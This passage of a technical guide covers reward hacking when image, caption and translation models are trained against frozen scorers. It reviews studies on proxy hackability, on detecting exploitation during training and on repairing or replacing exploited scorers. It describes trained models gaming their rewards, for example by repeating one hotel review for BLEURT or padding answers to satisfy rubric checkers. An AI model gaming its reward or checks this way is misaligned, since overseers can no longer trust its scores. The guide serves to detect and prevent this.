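Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all randomised generators as the true reward does. Ranking single outputs correctly does not guarantee this. Suppose we change the frisbee scorer's score for the garbled caption to 0.10, its true quality, and leave the other scores alone. The scorer now ranks all three captions correctly. A generator that always writes the vague caption gets an average score of 0.60, which is also its true average. A generator that writes the precise caption 74% of the time and the garbled one 26% gets an average score of 0.58, but its true average is 0.62. The scorer ranks the two generators in the wrong order because it slightly underrates the precise caption.

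This hackability is harmless here, since training on the repaired scorer would still lead to the precise caption. If each generator could write only one caption, the repaired scorer would be unhackable. More generally, Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite set of generators that do not all behave alike, some unhackable proxy exists that is informative but does not rank them exactly as the true reward does. Considering only generators that already score well on the proxy does not help, because infinitely many mixtures remain.

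### What carries over to a frozen matching model

Several of these results do not depend on how the scorer was trained. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ depends on the scores only through their ranks. The limit $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ depends on the distribution of true quality under the reference model, so it holds for any scorer if that distribution is roughly normal. Selection for errors and the hackability theorem apply to any imperfect reward.

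The data limit does not carry over to CLIP, because the proof assumes that everything known about true quality comes from $M$ comparisons of outputs. CLIP's training pairs record which captions belong to which images, not which of two outputs people prefer, so substituting their number for $M$ would be meaningless. There is also no reason to expect the fitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to match.

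Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on the generator's own outputs, so the proxies were most reliable when optimisation began. A matching model may never have been trained on such outputs, so its errors could matter from the first step. Quality might then peak early or never rise.

*Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) contains the closest direct comparison. Three annotators judged whether each of 27,500 generated images matched its prompt. The table shows how often a matching image outscored a non-matching one for the same prompt, where 0.5 is chance.

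| Scorer | Trained on preferences | Varied prompts | Counting | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 0.671 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
| BLIP-2 | No | 0.683 | 0.565 | 0.613 |
| ImageReward | Yes | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.774 |
| PickScore | Yes | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.785 |

Kim and colleagues then used each scorer to pick the best of 16, 64 and 256 images. BLIP-2's choices got worse as the number of images grew, and some of CLIP's became less realistic. The preference-trained scorers generally did better, though some of ImageReward's choices showed objects only partly in view. This is what one would expect if image quality peaks earlier with weaker scorers, but the evidence is a set of example images, with no curve of average quality.

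Experiments that search among generated images suggest that moderate optimisation against a matching score often improves the images overall but makes them worse in some respects. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025), choosing images by CLIP score lowered their aesthetic score, and vice versa. Yet a language model that graded the images on five qualities generally rated both sets above images made without search. In a separate test with simple object categories, longer searches with CLIP or DINO, another image encoder, made the images less and less varied.

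*Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) likewise warns that CLIPScore may trade visual quality for closeness to the prompt, and reports the least reward hacking with ImageReward and a large vision-language model. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) compared eight scorers in a short search. Every scorer improved the images on all the measures and did best on its own measure. ImageReward and HPSv2 had the best average rank among single scorers.

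None of these studies plotted human ratings against KL divergence for a frozen matching model, so it is unknown whether either formula fits or whether ratings peak at a higher KL divergence with larger matching models. Someone with a scorer and a generator can measure the best-of-$n$ curve before training. They would sample 1,000 outputs for each of 100 prompts, take the highest-scoring output among the first 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,000, and have people rate these without knowing which is which. There would be at most 600 outputs to rate, and the curve would cover KL divergences up to about 6. If the ratings peak at $n = 16$, the scorer is probably too weak for a long training run.

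For applying the result to reinforcement learning, the proxy score at the peak is more useful than the KL divergence, because the two methods agreed much more closely when compared by proxy score. Training can still reach outputs too rare to appear among 1,000 samples, so a curve that is still rising at the end does not show that a long run is safe.

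## Detecting exploitation of the scorer during training

Tests before training can miss rare exploits, so someone also has to monitor the training run. The table lists checks that are more informative than the proxy reward, roughly in order of the resources they require.

| Check | Pattern when the generator exploits the scorer |
|---|---|
| Read the highest-scoring samples | The top outputs share a phrase, layout or colour scheme that the prompts did not ask for |
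| Track length, repetition, diversity and KL divergence | A statistic leaves the range found in human examples, or different prompts start to get similar outputs |
| Score the outputs with held-out scorers | The proxy reward rises while held-out scores stall or fall |
| Ask people | People prefer an earlier version of the generator, although the later one earns more reward |

### Reading the highest-scoring samples

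The check used before training, sorting outputs by score and reading from the top, takes only a few minutes to repeat at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the generator). For language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives two typical signs of over-optimisation: long, confident answers that are no more helpful than before, and rare tokens repeated for no reason.

Some defects are obvious from a single image. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) mentions unrequested, garbled text, which some reward models encouraged. A gradual drift in style is harder to see, so the paper compares each image with the frozen base model's image for the same prompt. It uses these comparisons as extra rewards, but viewing the two images side by side is just as useful for monitoring.

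A vision-language model can do some of the inspection. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, used one to check images at fixed intervals during training. On 200 test samples, three such models agreed with human experts 84% to 90.5% of the time, and each check cost about $0.015. To prepare the detector, the researchers collected images from the early stages of collapse under each reward and had a model summarise the signs. The detector therefore looks for known kinds of damage and may miss new ones.

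### Length, repetition, diversity and KL divergence

Whether a statistic rises or falls depends on the scorer. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained language models against learned reward models on three tasks. With a reward for helpfulness, the share of replies written as lists rose to about 50% in several runs, compared with about 8% in the scorer's training data. With a reward for summary quality, both the summaries and the longest passage copied from the source doubled in length. With a reward for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, probably because a summary that makes fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

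A fixed limit on length would have caught only one of these problems. It is better to measure the range of each statistic in good human examples before training, then investigate when the generator's average moves well outside it. The range also helps distinguish a mild preference in the data from an exploit. In the summary data, people preferred slightly longer summaries, but the trained model wrote summaries much longer than even the preferred ones.

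KL divergence rises in any run that changes the generator, so its level alone is weak evidence of exploitation. A sudden jump or a very high value on a few prompts is stronger evidence. If the generator always answers a prompt with a sentence to which the reference model assigns a probability of $10^{-20}$, the divergence on that prompt is about 46 nats. This would reveal a stock answer even if the answer were fluent and of normal length.

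### One hotel review for hundreds of sentences

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used translation metrics as training rewards to find the metrics' flaws. One was BLEURT, a matching model built on the language model BERT. It compares a translation with a human reference and predicts how people would rate it.

The researchers first trained translation models on human translations, then fine-tuned them with minimum risk training. For each source sentence, this method takes a set of candidate translations from the model (12 in this study) and trains the model to raise their average score, weighted by their probabilities. Like a policy gradient, it works with any frozen metric.

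The table shows how English-to-German translation scores had changed by the time the reward metric peaked. A fall of more than 100% means a positive score became negative.

| Metric | Trained on BLEURT | Trained on COMET |
|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | +15% | +2% |
| BLEU (word overlap) | −100% | −15% |
| BERTScore | −107% | −3% |
| COMET | −435% | +13% |
| UniTE | −423% | +11% |

The model trained on BLEURT had largely stopped translating. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it gave the same German hotel review, which contained the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit" (roughly "helphelpful"). For another 386, it gave a version that differed by one capital letter. BLEURT scored the review at 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you."

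A simple diversity measure would have revealed the problem. Yan and colleagues calculated the entropy of the output frequencies, which is highest when every output is different. The maximum for 3,003 sentences is 11.55 bits, and the human translations reached it. The model trained on BLEURT scored 6.58 bits, as if it had produced only about 96 different outputs equally often.

Training into Chinese also collapsed, with BLEURT up 29% and BLEU down 97%. Into Finnish, BLEURT rose by only 2% while BLEU fell by 51%, so a run can collapse even when the proxy reward rises only slightly. The three runs into English did not collapse: BLEU fell by 1% to 7%, while COMET and UniTE rose. BLEURT peaked within 550 steps in those runs, but took 1,400 to 5,750 steps in the three runs out of English. It is therefore worth checking a run whose reward keeps climbing long after similar runs have levelled off,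 or whose reward surges late, as it did before Huang and colleagues' answer verifier failed.

Yan and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is biased training data. The English–German corpus contains many similar hotel reviews, which made such sentences easy for the generator to produce. BLEURT's training data came partly from the same translation corpora, with a large amount of synthetic data added, and this may have made it score such sentences too highly. Yan and colleagues did not test this explanation by retraining BLEURT without the reviews.

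The second cause is the way a metric computes its score. BARTScore rates a translation by the probability a language model assigns to it, which favours text that is easy to generate. A German-to-English model trained on BARTScore produced strings of repeated "Mallorca!" and gave one such string for 141 different sentences. When the reward was instead the probability of the reference given the translation, the model learned endings that it could add to a correct translation without lowering the score.

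They tried two remedies. One was to keep training on human translations at the same time, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{risk}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{human}}$$

where the second term is the usual loss for predicting each word of a human translation. With $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, BLEU and BERTScore held steady and the metrics trained on human ratings improved. The other remedy was to combine BLEURT with a second metric. With either BERTScore or COMET added, the output entropy returned to 11.55, and the combination with COMET raised COMET and UniTE by about 14.5%. The evidence for both remedies comes from automatic metrics, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that comparing metrics cannot reveal a flaw that all of them share.

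### What other scorers recorded during image training

Hong and colleagues tracked eight scorers while training Janus-Pro, a 1-billion-parameter image generator, for about 3,000 steps. The rewards were HPS, a preference scorer; GDino, an object detector that checks for the things named in the prompt; and ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

| Reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Visual signs |
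|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | GDino, ORM | Vivid backgrounds, over-saturated colour |
| GDino | GDino | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | Simple scenes built around objects |
| ORM | ORM | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | Simple scenes built around objects |
| HPS + GDino | Both, more moderately | No clear fall reported | Colours still over-saturated |

PickScore and two broader scorers, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, did not rise consistently under any reward. The HPS run began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Every reward also led to distorted structures, such as misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

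To find out why no reward discouraged these distortions, Hong and colleagues collected 202 image pairs, each with a clean image and a visibly defective one for the same prompt. They counted a tie as half a correct answer.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Defective image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
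| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

Accuracy ranged from 39% to 68%, where guessing would give 50%. GDino and ORM usually gave both images the same score, but when their scores differed, they were right about three times in four. HPS and DeQA did no better than chance, and the last two scorers scored the defective image higher more often than chance would likely explain. None of the eight would reliably detect distorted limbs, although a detector the researchers built for this purpose reached 80%.

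Despite the defects, the trained models did better on some benchmarks. On WISE, where GPT-4o rates consistency with the prompt, realism and appearance, the untrained model scored 0.278 and the models in the table above scored between 0.329 and 0.379. Even their realism ratings rose. A benchmark score above the starting point therefore does not rule out exploitation. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro, however, training on HPS lowered the WISE score from 0.469 to 0.451, possibly because the larger model had less left to gain. Its appearance rating rose from 0.553 to 0.653, but its realism rating fell from 0.547 to 0.475.

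Ba and colleagues show the timing more clearly. They trained an image generator with CLIP as its only reward and recorded the percentage change in four scores. The second column shows how often each scorer correctly predicted which of two images people preferred.

| Scorer | Accuracy | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (the reward) | 60.3% | +3.4% | +6.6% | +7.3% |
| ICT | 87.6% | +0.3% | +4.5% | +6.2% |
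| HPS | 72.9% | −0.1% | −2.6% | −2.8% |
| HP | 88.5% | −0.1% | −1.0% | −4.4% |

Until step 200, CLIP's score rose with almost no loss on other measures. By step 400, the two most accurate scorers, ICT and HP, had moved in opposite directions. Ba and colleagues group ICT with CLIP as a measure of how well the image fits the text, whereas HP measures human preference. A held-out scorer therefore needs to measure qualities that the reward ignores, and high accuracy on ordinary images does not guarantee that it will.

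Averages can also hide damage to some of the images. Ba and colleagues suggest counting the images that improve on every scorer and those that get worse on every scorer. In one comparison, the average scores of a CLIP-trained model rose or barely moved on all seven scorers. Yet only 8.1% of its images scored better than the original model's on all four of the scorers above, and 9.1% scored worse on all four. If each scorer independently had an even chance of preferring either image, both figures would be 6.25%. For a model trained on HP, the figures were 13.7% and 4.1%, which is much better evidence of a general improvement.

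### How much does agreement between scorers show?

A held-out scorer can share errors with the reward. Suppose the training score is the sum of true quality and two errors, one of which also affects the held-out score, and that all three parts are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. Outputs that score 3 points above average on the training score are then, on average, 2 points above average on the held-out score but only 1 point above average in quality. The training score is inflated by 2 points, but comparing it with the held-out score reveals only 1 of them.

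A second scorer can miss exploitation of the first if both share a pretrained base, even when their fine-tuning differs. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times to make 25 reward models per task. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. The researchers then used one reward model to pick the best of many outputs and scored its choices with the others. Reward models from the same pretrained copy as the one that picked the outputs gave them higher scores than models from other copies did.

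Exploitation can also go undetected when the evaluator and the scorer share training data. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their generators with a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data, and with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen that data. Evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more cases in which quality fell as KL divergence grew. A shared architecture is another risk. Luo and colleagues' second retrieval model had the same architecture as the one used for training and gave almost the same figures.

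Even scorers from different companies can miss the same problems if they receive the same instructions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained a language model to satisfy rubrics (written lists of criteria), with another language model checking each criterion. They monitored training with a panel of three models from different developers. The training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off when the checker was weak, but the two scores stayed close when it was strong.

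The apparent success came from a panel that used the same rubrics as the checker. In the medical run with the strong checker, judges who saw the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but the same kind of judges, asked for an overall verdict without the rubric, preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to things it should avoid or get right.

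Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a more sensitive way to use the panel. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the checker had newly accepted since the last one and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak checker, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions, while with the strong one it stayed between 15% and 21%. Looking only at new gains shows what the model is currently learning, while an average over all criteria also includes what it could already do. The same calculation would work for an answer verifier, using answers it has only recently begun to accept.

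Scorers with a common base sometimes disagree. BERTScore and BLEURT are both built on BERT, yet BERTScore collapsed when BLEURT was the reward. HPS, which is built on CLIP, fell during Ba and colleagues' CLIP run. A related scorer is worth tracking because a fall in its score is informative, but a rise should count for less than one from a scorer with a different base and different training data.

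### Separating exploitation from legitimate change

Word-overlap metrics also penalise better wording, so a falling score does not always mean exploitation. When Yan and colleagues used COMET as the reward, BLEU fell by 15%, but UniTE rose by 11% and BLEURT by 2%. They interpret this as a shift towards translations with the right meaning in different words. The small rise in BLEURT supports that reading better than the rise in UniTE does, because UniTE has the same pretrained base as COMET.

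Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, found a similar pattern without reward training. For each English sentence, they generated 20 Chinese translations and used COMET to choose the one most like the others. BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2, while COMET rose from 87.2 to 88.4. Earlier studies found that people prefer translations chosen this way to a model's default output, so the fall in BLEU is probably misleading.

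The rise in COMET is misleading too. Among translations whose word-overlap score did not change, COMET rose by almost 2 points. If COMET had not been used to choose the translations, a gain of that size would mean that people preferred the new translation about 95% of the time. Choosing with BLEURT also inflated COMET, though by less. At the 2024 WMT translation competition, a system that used COMET to choose its translations came first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in human evaluation. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, the next year's organisers, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), warned that their automatic ranking might favour such systems and said that a human ranking would replace it.

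Pombal and colleagues propose a partial correction. They train a small model on outputs that no metric has influenced, to predict the affected metric's score from several other metrics, and use its predictions in place of the inflated scores. For monitoring, one could fit such a model on the reference model's outputs and track how far the proxy reward rises above the prediction. However, the correction ranked the strongest translation systems only slightly more accurately than COMET did, partly because selection had inflated the other metrics as well.

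An easier test is to score each output against the wrong input. A good caption should score much lower on a randomly chosen photograph than on its own. If the score on the wrong photographs rises during training almost as fast as the score on the right ones, the generator has found text that scores well with any photograph, like the hotel review. This test would miss the garbled frisbee caption, which scores well only on pictures of dogs and frisbees. Reading the outputs whose reference score fell most can catch that kind of exploit. If they contain correct details or synonyms that the references lack, the change is probably legitimate, whereas repeated words and broken endings point to exploitation.

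When these tests are inconclusive, human raters should compare outputs from two checkpoints, shown in random order and without scores, and say which is better overall. Mahmoud and colleagues' result suggests withholding the scorer's criteria from the raters, since those criteria may omit whatever has gone wrong. With 200 pairs and no ties, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so a later checkpoint that wins only 40% of comparisons is probably worse.

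### When to stop a run

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated many training runs to test a rule that stops training after two consecutive falls in a held-out score and keeps the best checkpoint. In 60% of the reinforcement learning runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell, while in the others it kept rising.

| Stopping rule | Declining runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
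|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive falls in the held-out score | 99% | 1.5% |
| Always stop at 65% of planned training | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 38% | 25% |

The training loss levelled off at about the same time in declining and healthy runs, so it could not be used to tell them apart. Checking every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned computing time, compared with less than 1% when checking every 30%. Requiring four falls in a row almost never stopped a run, probably because too few evaluations remained after the peak. With very noisy scores, the two-fall rule stopped only 70% of declining runs, along with 14% of healthy ones. Zhang and colleagues have not tried the rule on real training runs, where quality may fall more gradually and the held-out scorer may itself be wrong.

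Noise alone can trigger the rule. If quality is flat and the measurement errors are independent, any three consecutive evaluations have a one-in-six chance of being in falling order. Using the same prompts every time and requiring the total fall to exceed twice its standard error both make false alarms less likely. Comparing a checkpoint with earlier ones from the same run is also safer than comparing it with another run. When Arunkumar and colleagues trained twice on an exact reward, changing only the random seed, true reward ended at 0.838 and 0.905.

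Mahmoud and colleagues found a stopping signal that doesn't require a second scorer. They put the rubric into the generator's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became once the rubric was removed. The difference shrinks as the generator learns to answer as if it had seen the rubric. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, whereas the training reward peaked at or near the end of every run. The method requires written criteria that the generator can read, so it does not suit an ordinary captioner.

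A reasonable stopping rule for training against a frozen matching model uses two held-out scorers, chosen before training, whose pretrained bases and training data differ from the reward model's. One of them should measure something the reward ignores, such as fluency or image defects. After every 5% of the run, both score samples from the same few hundred prompts. Training stops if either score falls twice in a row by more than the noise while the proxy reward rises, or if inspecting the samples confirms an exploit. It also stops if neither score has improved over five evaluations, since further training adds KL divergence for no visible benefit.

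The checkpoint with the best held-out scores is the one to keep, even if training continued past it. Selecting on those scores slightly inflates them, so the final evaluation needs a measure that was not used for selection. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025), for example, uses one metric only for selection and reports results with several others and human ratings. Human raters should then compare the chosen checkpoint with an earlier one and with the reference model. If they do not prefer it to the earlier checkpoint, the earlier one is the better choice because it has had less training against a flawed scorer.

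## Repairing or replacing a scorer that is being exploited

Resuming training after an exploit has stopped a run requires a better reward and an earlier checkpoint. Suppose every caption the generator now samples for a photograph ends in the same garbled words. A new penalty on those words lowers all the captions' scores equally, so subtracting the baseline cancels it, and there are none without them to reinforce. Ba and colleagues report that runs are hard to recover once the damage is significant. Their system therefore returns to a stable checkpoint at the first mild signs of exploitation and drops the scorer responsible.

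### Adding a scorer for the observed flaw

If the exploited outputs share a recognisable defect, the simplest repair is to add a second scorer that penalises it. Hong and colleagues' image generators produced duplicated limbs and misshapen objects under every reward, so they built a scorer called ArtifactReward. It uses Qwen2.5-VL, a frozen vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, which is given an image and asked whether it contains unintended defects. The score is the model's probability of answering "no" when "yes" and "no" are treated as the only possible answers.

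The method changes no weights. It uses about 200 generated images, some clean and some defective, only to improve the wording of the question. In each round, a language model examines images that the scorer misjudges with the current question, describes what went wrong and rewrites the question. The program keeps the versions that lead the scorer to give the right answers the highest probability. The initial question asked whether anything in the image looked unrealistic. An optimised one mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

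Hong and colleagues then added this score to several rewards and repeated their training runs on the 1-billion-parameter generator. GPT-4o rated the results.

| Reward | Realism, without → with ArtifactReward | Appearance, without → with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.61 → 0.55 |
| GDino | 0.41 → 0.56 | 0.44 → 0.51 |
| ORM | 0.48 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| HPS + GDino | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.60 → 0.52 |
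| Four scorers together | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.57 → 0.52 |

Going from HPS to four scorers raised realism by only 0.04, while adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised it by 0.13. Choosing a scorer that targets the defect mattered more than using many scorers. The lower appearance ratings in three rows are probably due to less saturated colour, and they are still well above the untrained model's 0.38. Training with HPS alone had lowered the 7-billion-parameter generator's realism to 0.47, and adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.66.

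The repair requires a few hundred labels and one more model call per image. However, ArtifactReward gave the defective image the higher score in 39 of 202 test pairs, and its true error rate is higher if those pairs overlap with the images used to tune the question. It is also frozen, so the generator could learn to exploit it too in a longer run.

### Averaging scorers or taking the minimum

Combining several scorers of the same quality doesn't require diagnosing the flaw. The hope is that they make different mistakes. In the frisbee example, a second scorer might also score the precise caption above the vague one, but without scoring the garbled one too highly.

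| Caption | First scorer | Second scorer | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (vague) | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.55 |
| B (precise) | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.725 | 0.70 |
| C (garbled) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.700 | 0.50 |

The mean and the minimum both rank the precise caption first, but its lead over the garbled one is 0.025 with the mean and 0.20 with the minimum. The minimum is safer when a single scorer is fooled, because one low score from another scorer is enough to block the exploit. However, one scorer that wrongly gives a good output a low score can also block that output. The minimum also requires scores on a common scale, since otherwise the scorer with the lowest range always determines the result. A compromise is to subtract a penalty for disagreement from the mean. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists all three rules among the standard ways to use an ensemble, or group of scorers.

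If the second scorer gave the garbled caption 0.85, that caption would win under both rules. The effect of shared errors on an average is easy to calculate. If each of $k$ scorers has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

In the earlier calculation, with quality and error independent and equally variable, half of the gain in one scorer's score was a gain in quality. Averaging five such scorers raises that share to 83% if their errors are independent, but only to 63% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, the share cannot exceed 67%, however many scorers are averaged.

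The correlation on ordinary outputs may also understate the problem. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that using different seeds or models does not guarantee different errors on the outputs that optimisation reaches. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of separately pretrained reward models resisted hacking better than ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning, but neither kind eliminated hacking because all members shared some failures. Disagreement between members can also be a poor warning of errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* describes an experiment by Gleave and Irving in which the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors, perhaps because all the members came from one language model.

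An ensemble may also fail to prevent late collapse. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model was trained with a reward based on the judgements of several evaluator models. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but late in training the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, still fell while the reward kept rising.

An ensemble of $k$ full models takes about $k$ times the scoring computation of one model. Lighter versions give one shared network several output layers or several small sets of added weights, or average the weights of several reward models into one. *UMM-RM* cites a comparison in which the small sets of added weights worked better than separate output layers. All of these methods reduce computation by sharing a base model, which is also a likely source of shared errors.

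### When an extra scorer makes the reward worse

Adding a weak scorer to a good one can make the results worse. Ba and colleagues trained an image generator on weighted sums of the CLIP, HPS, ICT and HP scores. Of these scorers, ICT and HP were the best at predicting human preferences. With the best of four weightings, 13.4% of images beat the original model's on all four scorers, slightly fewer than the 13.7% from training on HP alone.

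Their own method limits how far it pushes each score. For each prompt, they sample 50 images before training and keep those that no other image beats on every scorer. Training then moves towards the scores of these images, so it does not push a prompt towards a score it cannot reach. Adding the vision-language model's checks for early damage raised the share of images that improved on every scorer from 7.4% to 14.9%, and lowered the share that got worse on every scorer from 7.2% to 4.3%. After the weak scorers were gone, further training on ICT and HP brought these shares to 17.1% and 2.4%.

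Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred the full method to the original model in 76% of comparisons, to a sum of four scorers in 80%, and to HP alone in 61%. The smaller lead over HP alone suggests that people would also prefer HP alone to the sum, so the best single scorer is worth trying before adding others.

### Replacing scores with pairwise comparisons

Sometimes the problem is how training uses the scores. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pref-GRPO* that scorers often give nearly identical scores to images generated from the same prompt. GRPO then divides each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, which magnifies these small differences. Suppose four images score 0.860, 0.861, 0.862 and 0.863. The mean is 0.8615 and the standard deviation is 0.00112, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34.

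If the differences of 0.001 are random, the updates point in random directions and mostly slow learning down. A consistent bias is worse because a scorer that gives darker images an extra 0.001 pushes the generator towards darkness at full strength whenever the images are otherwise alike. In experiments, training on a scorer called UnifiedReward did produce unnaturally dark images.

Their remedy is to have a model compare every pair of images in the group. The reward for image $i$ is its win rate, the share of its $G-1$ comparisons that it wins:

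$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}\big(i\text{ beats }j\big)$$

Wang, Li and colleagues argue that win rates help because they spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. But their method still divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes this benefit. Four clearly ordered images have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which normalise to −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, the same values that any four evenly spaced scores would give. Any improvement has to come from a better ordering. That is plausible, since two similar images are easier to rank side by side than to score separately. Inconsistent verdicts can also partly cancel. If image A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D, then A, B and C each get an advantage of +0.58.

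The image generator FLUX.1-dev was trained with each method. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored how well the images followed 600 prompts, and ImageReward, which was not used in training, scored their quality.

| Reward | Prompt-following | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 1.34 |
| HPSv2 + CLIP | 61.8 | 1.30 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.6 | 1.38 |
| Pairwise win rate | 69.5 | 1.44 |

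The win-rate images also avoided the dark style and the over-saturated colours that HPSv2 produced. However, the comparisons came from UnifiedReward-Think, a different model from UnifiedReward, so the gain may come as much from a better judge as from comparing pairs. The earlier GARDO experiments also cast some doubt on whether the division is the main cause of hacking, because removing it there barely improved image quality.

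Comparing eight images in pairs takes at least 28 comparisons per prompt instead of eight scores. Setting a lower limit on the divisor also fixes clustered scores and takes less computation. With a limit of 0.05, the four scores above would get advantages between −0.03 and +0.03. Neither change helps with a flaw that affects large differences, and a judge biased toward dark images will favor them in pairs too.

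### Updating the reward against the generator's samples

A scorer that keeps learning can correct flaws that nobody has identified. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) use such a scorer in Adv-GRPO, the method described in *The Image as Its Own Reward*. They trained Stable Diffusion 3 with PickScore as the reward and collected eight reference images per prompt from a stronger generator, Qwen-Image. When the generated images score higher on average than the references, the method treats this as a sign of hacking and updates the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder to score the references higher.

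Adv-GRPO raised the PickScore from 21.70 to 22.78, almost the same as the 22.82 from ordinary Flow-GRPO. Human evaluators preferred its images for quality in 70% of comparisons with Flow-GRPO. They also preferred its images to the original model's for aesthetics in 72.6% of comparisons but found the quality worse, so updating the scorer did not remove all of PickScore's bias. A KL penalty held the score to 21.84 in this study, although in Flow-GRPO's own experiments a weak penalty reduced the reward very little.

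The text-accuracy reward comes from a fixed rule and can't be updated this way, so Mao and colleagues supplemented it with CLIP similarity to a reference image. The generator reached the same accuracy as Flow-GRPO, 0.91, and evaluators preferred its images for aesthetics in 85.3% of comparisons.

In another version, the reward came from a small classifier on top of DINO, a frozen image encoder, and the classifier kept learning to tell references from generated images throughout training. Evaluators preferred the results to those from a fixed DINO similarity reward in 66.3% of comparisons for quality and 75.2% for aesthetics. This is the most direct evidence here that updating the reward helps, though the comparison also replaces a similarity score with a classifier. It is unclear how precise these percentages are, because the main text reports 12,000 human judgements and the appendix reports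 300.

The reference images also determine what a repaired scorer rewards. Here they come from Qwen-Image, so the scorer learns to recognise images that look like them, including any faults they have. Even so, evaluators preferred the DINO version to a model fine-tuned directly on the references in over 70% of comparisons, which suggests that the method does more than copy them.

### Keeping the matching model frozen and training a discriminator

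Another option is to keep the matching model frozen and train only the fluency term. In *CgT-GAN*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) trained a captioner on photographs and a separate, unpaired collection of sentences. A discriminator built on the language model RoBERTa learned to distinguish generated captions from the collected sentences. The reward added the discriminator's score to a score from frozen CLIP, which compared each caption with a weighted average of the collected sentences that best fitted the photograph.

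| Reward | CIDEr, sentences from human captions | CIDEr, sentences from the web |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator only | 75.6 | 13.6 |
| Frozen CLIP only | 46.4 | 28.2 |
| Both | 108.1 | 49.8 |

The discriminator does not take the photograph as input, so it cannot detect a fluent caption that is wrong, and CLIP alone does little to keep the sentence fluent. Yu, Zhu and colleagues used only the discriminator for the first 150 steps, then gradually added CLIP over the next 2,350. Their captioner scored 96.9, while ESPER, which used the same CLIP encoder and fixed fluency terms, scored 78.2. Some of this lead probably comes from the new CLIP reward, since replacing it with plain cosine similarity lowered the best result from 108.1 to 88.9. All these scores are automatic. The captioner still made mistakes about the photograph, in one case describing a woman holding two phones as holding one.

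### What is lost when the scorer changes

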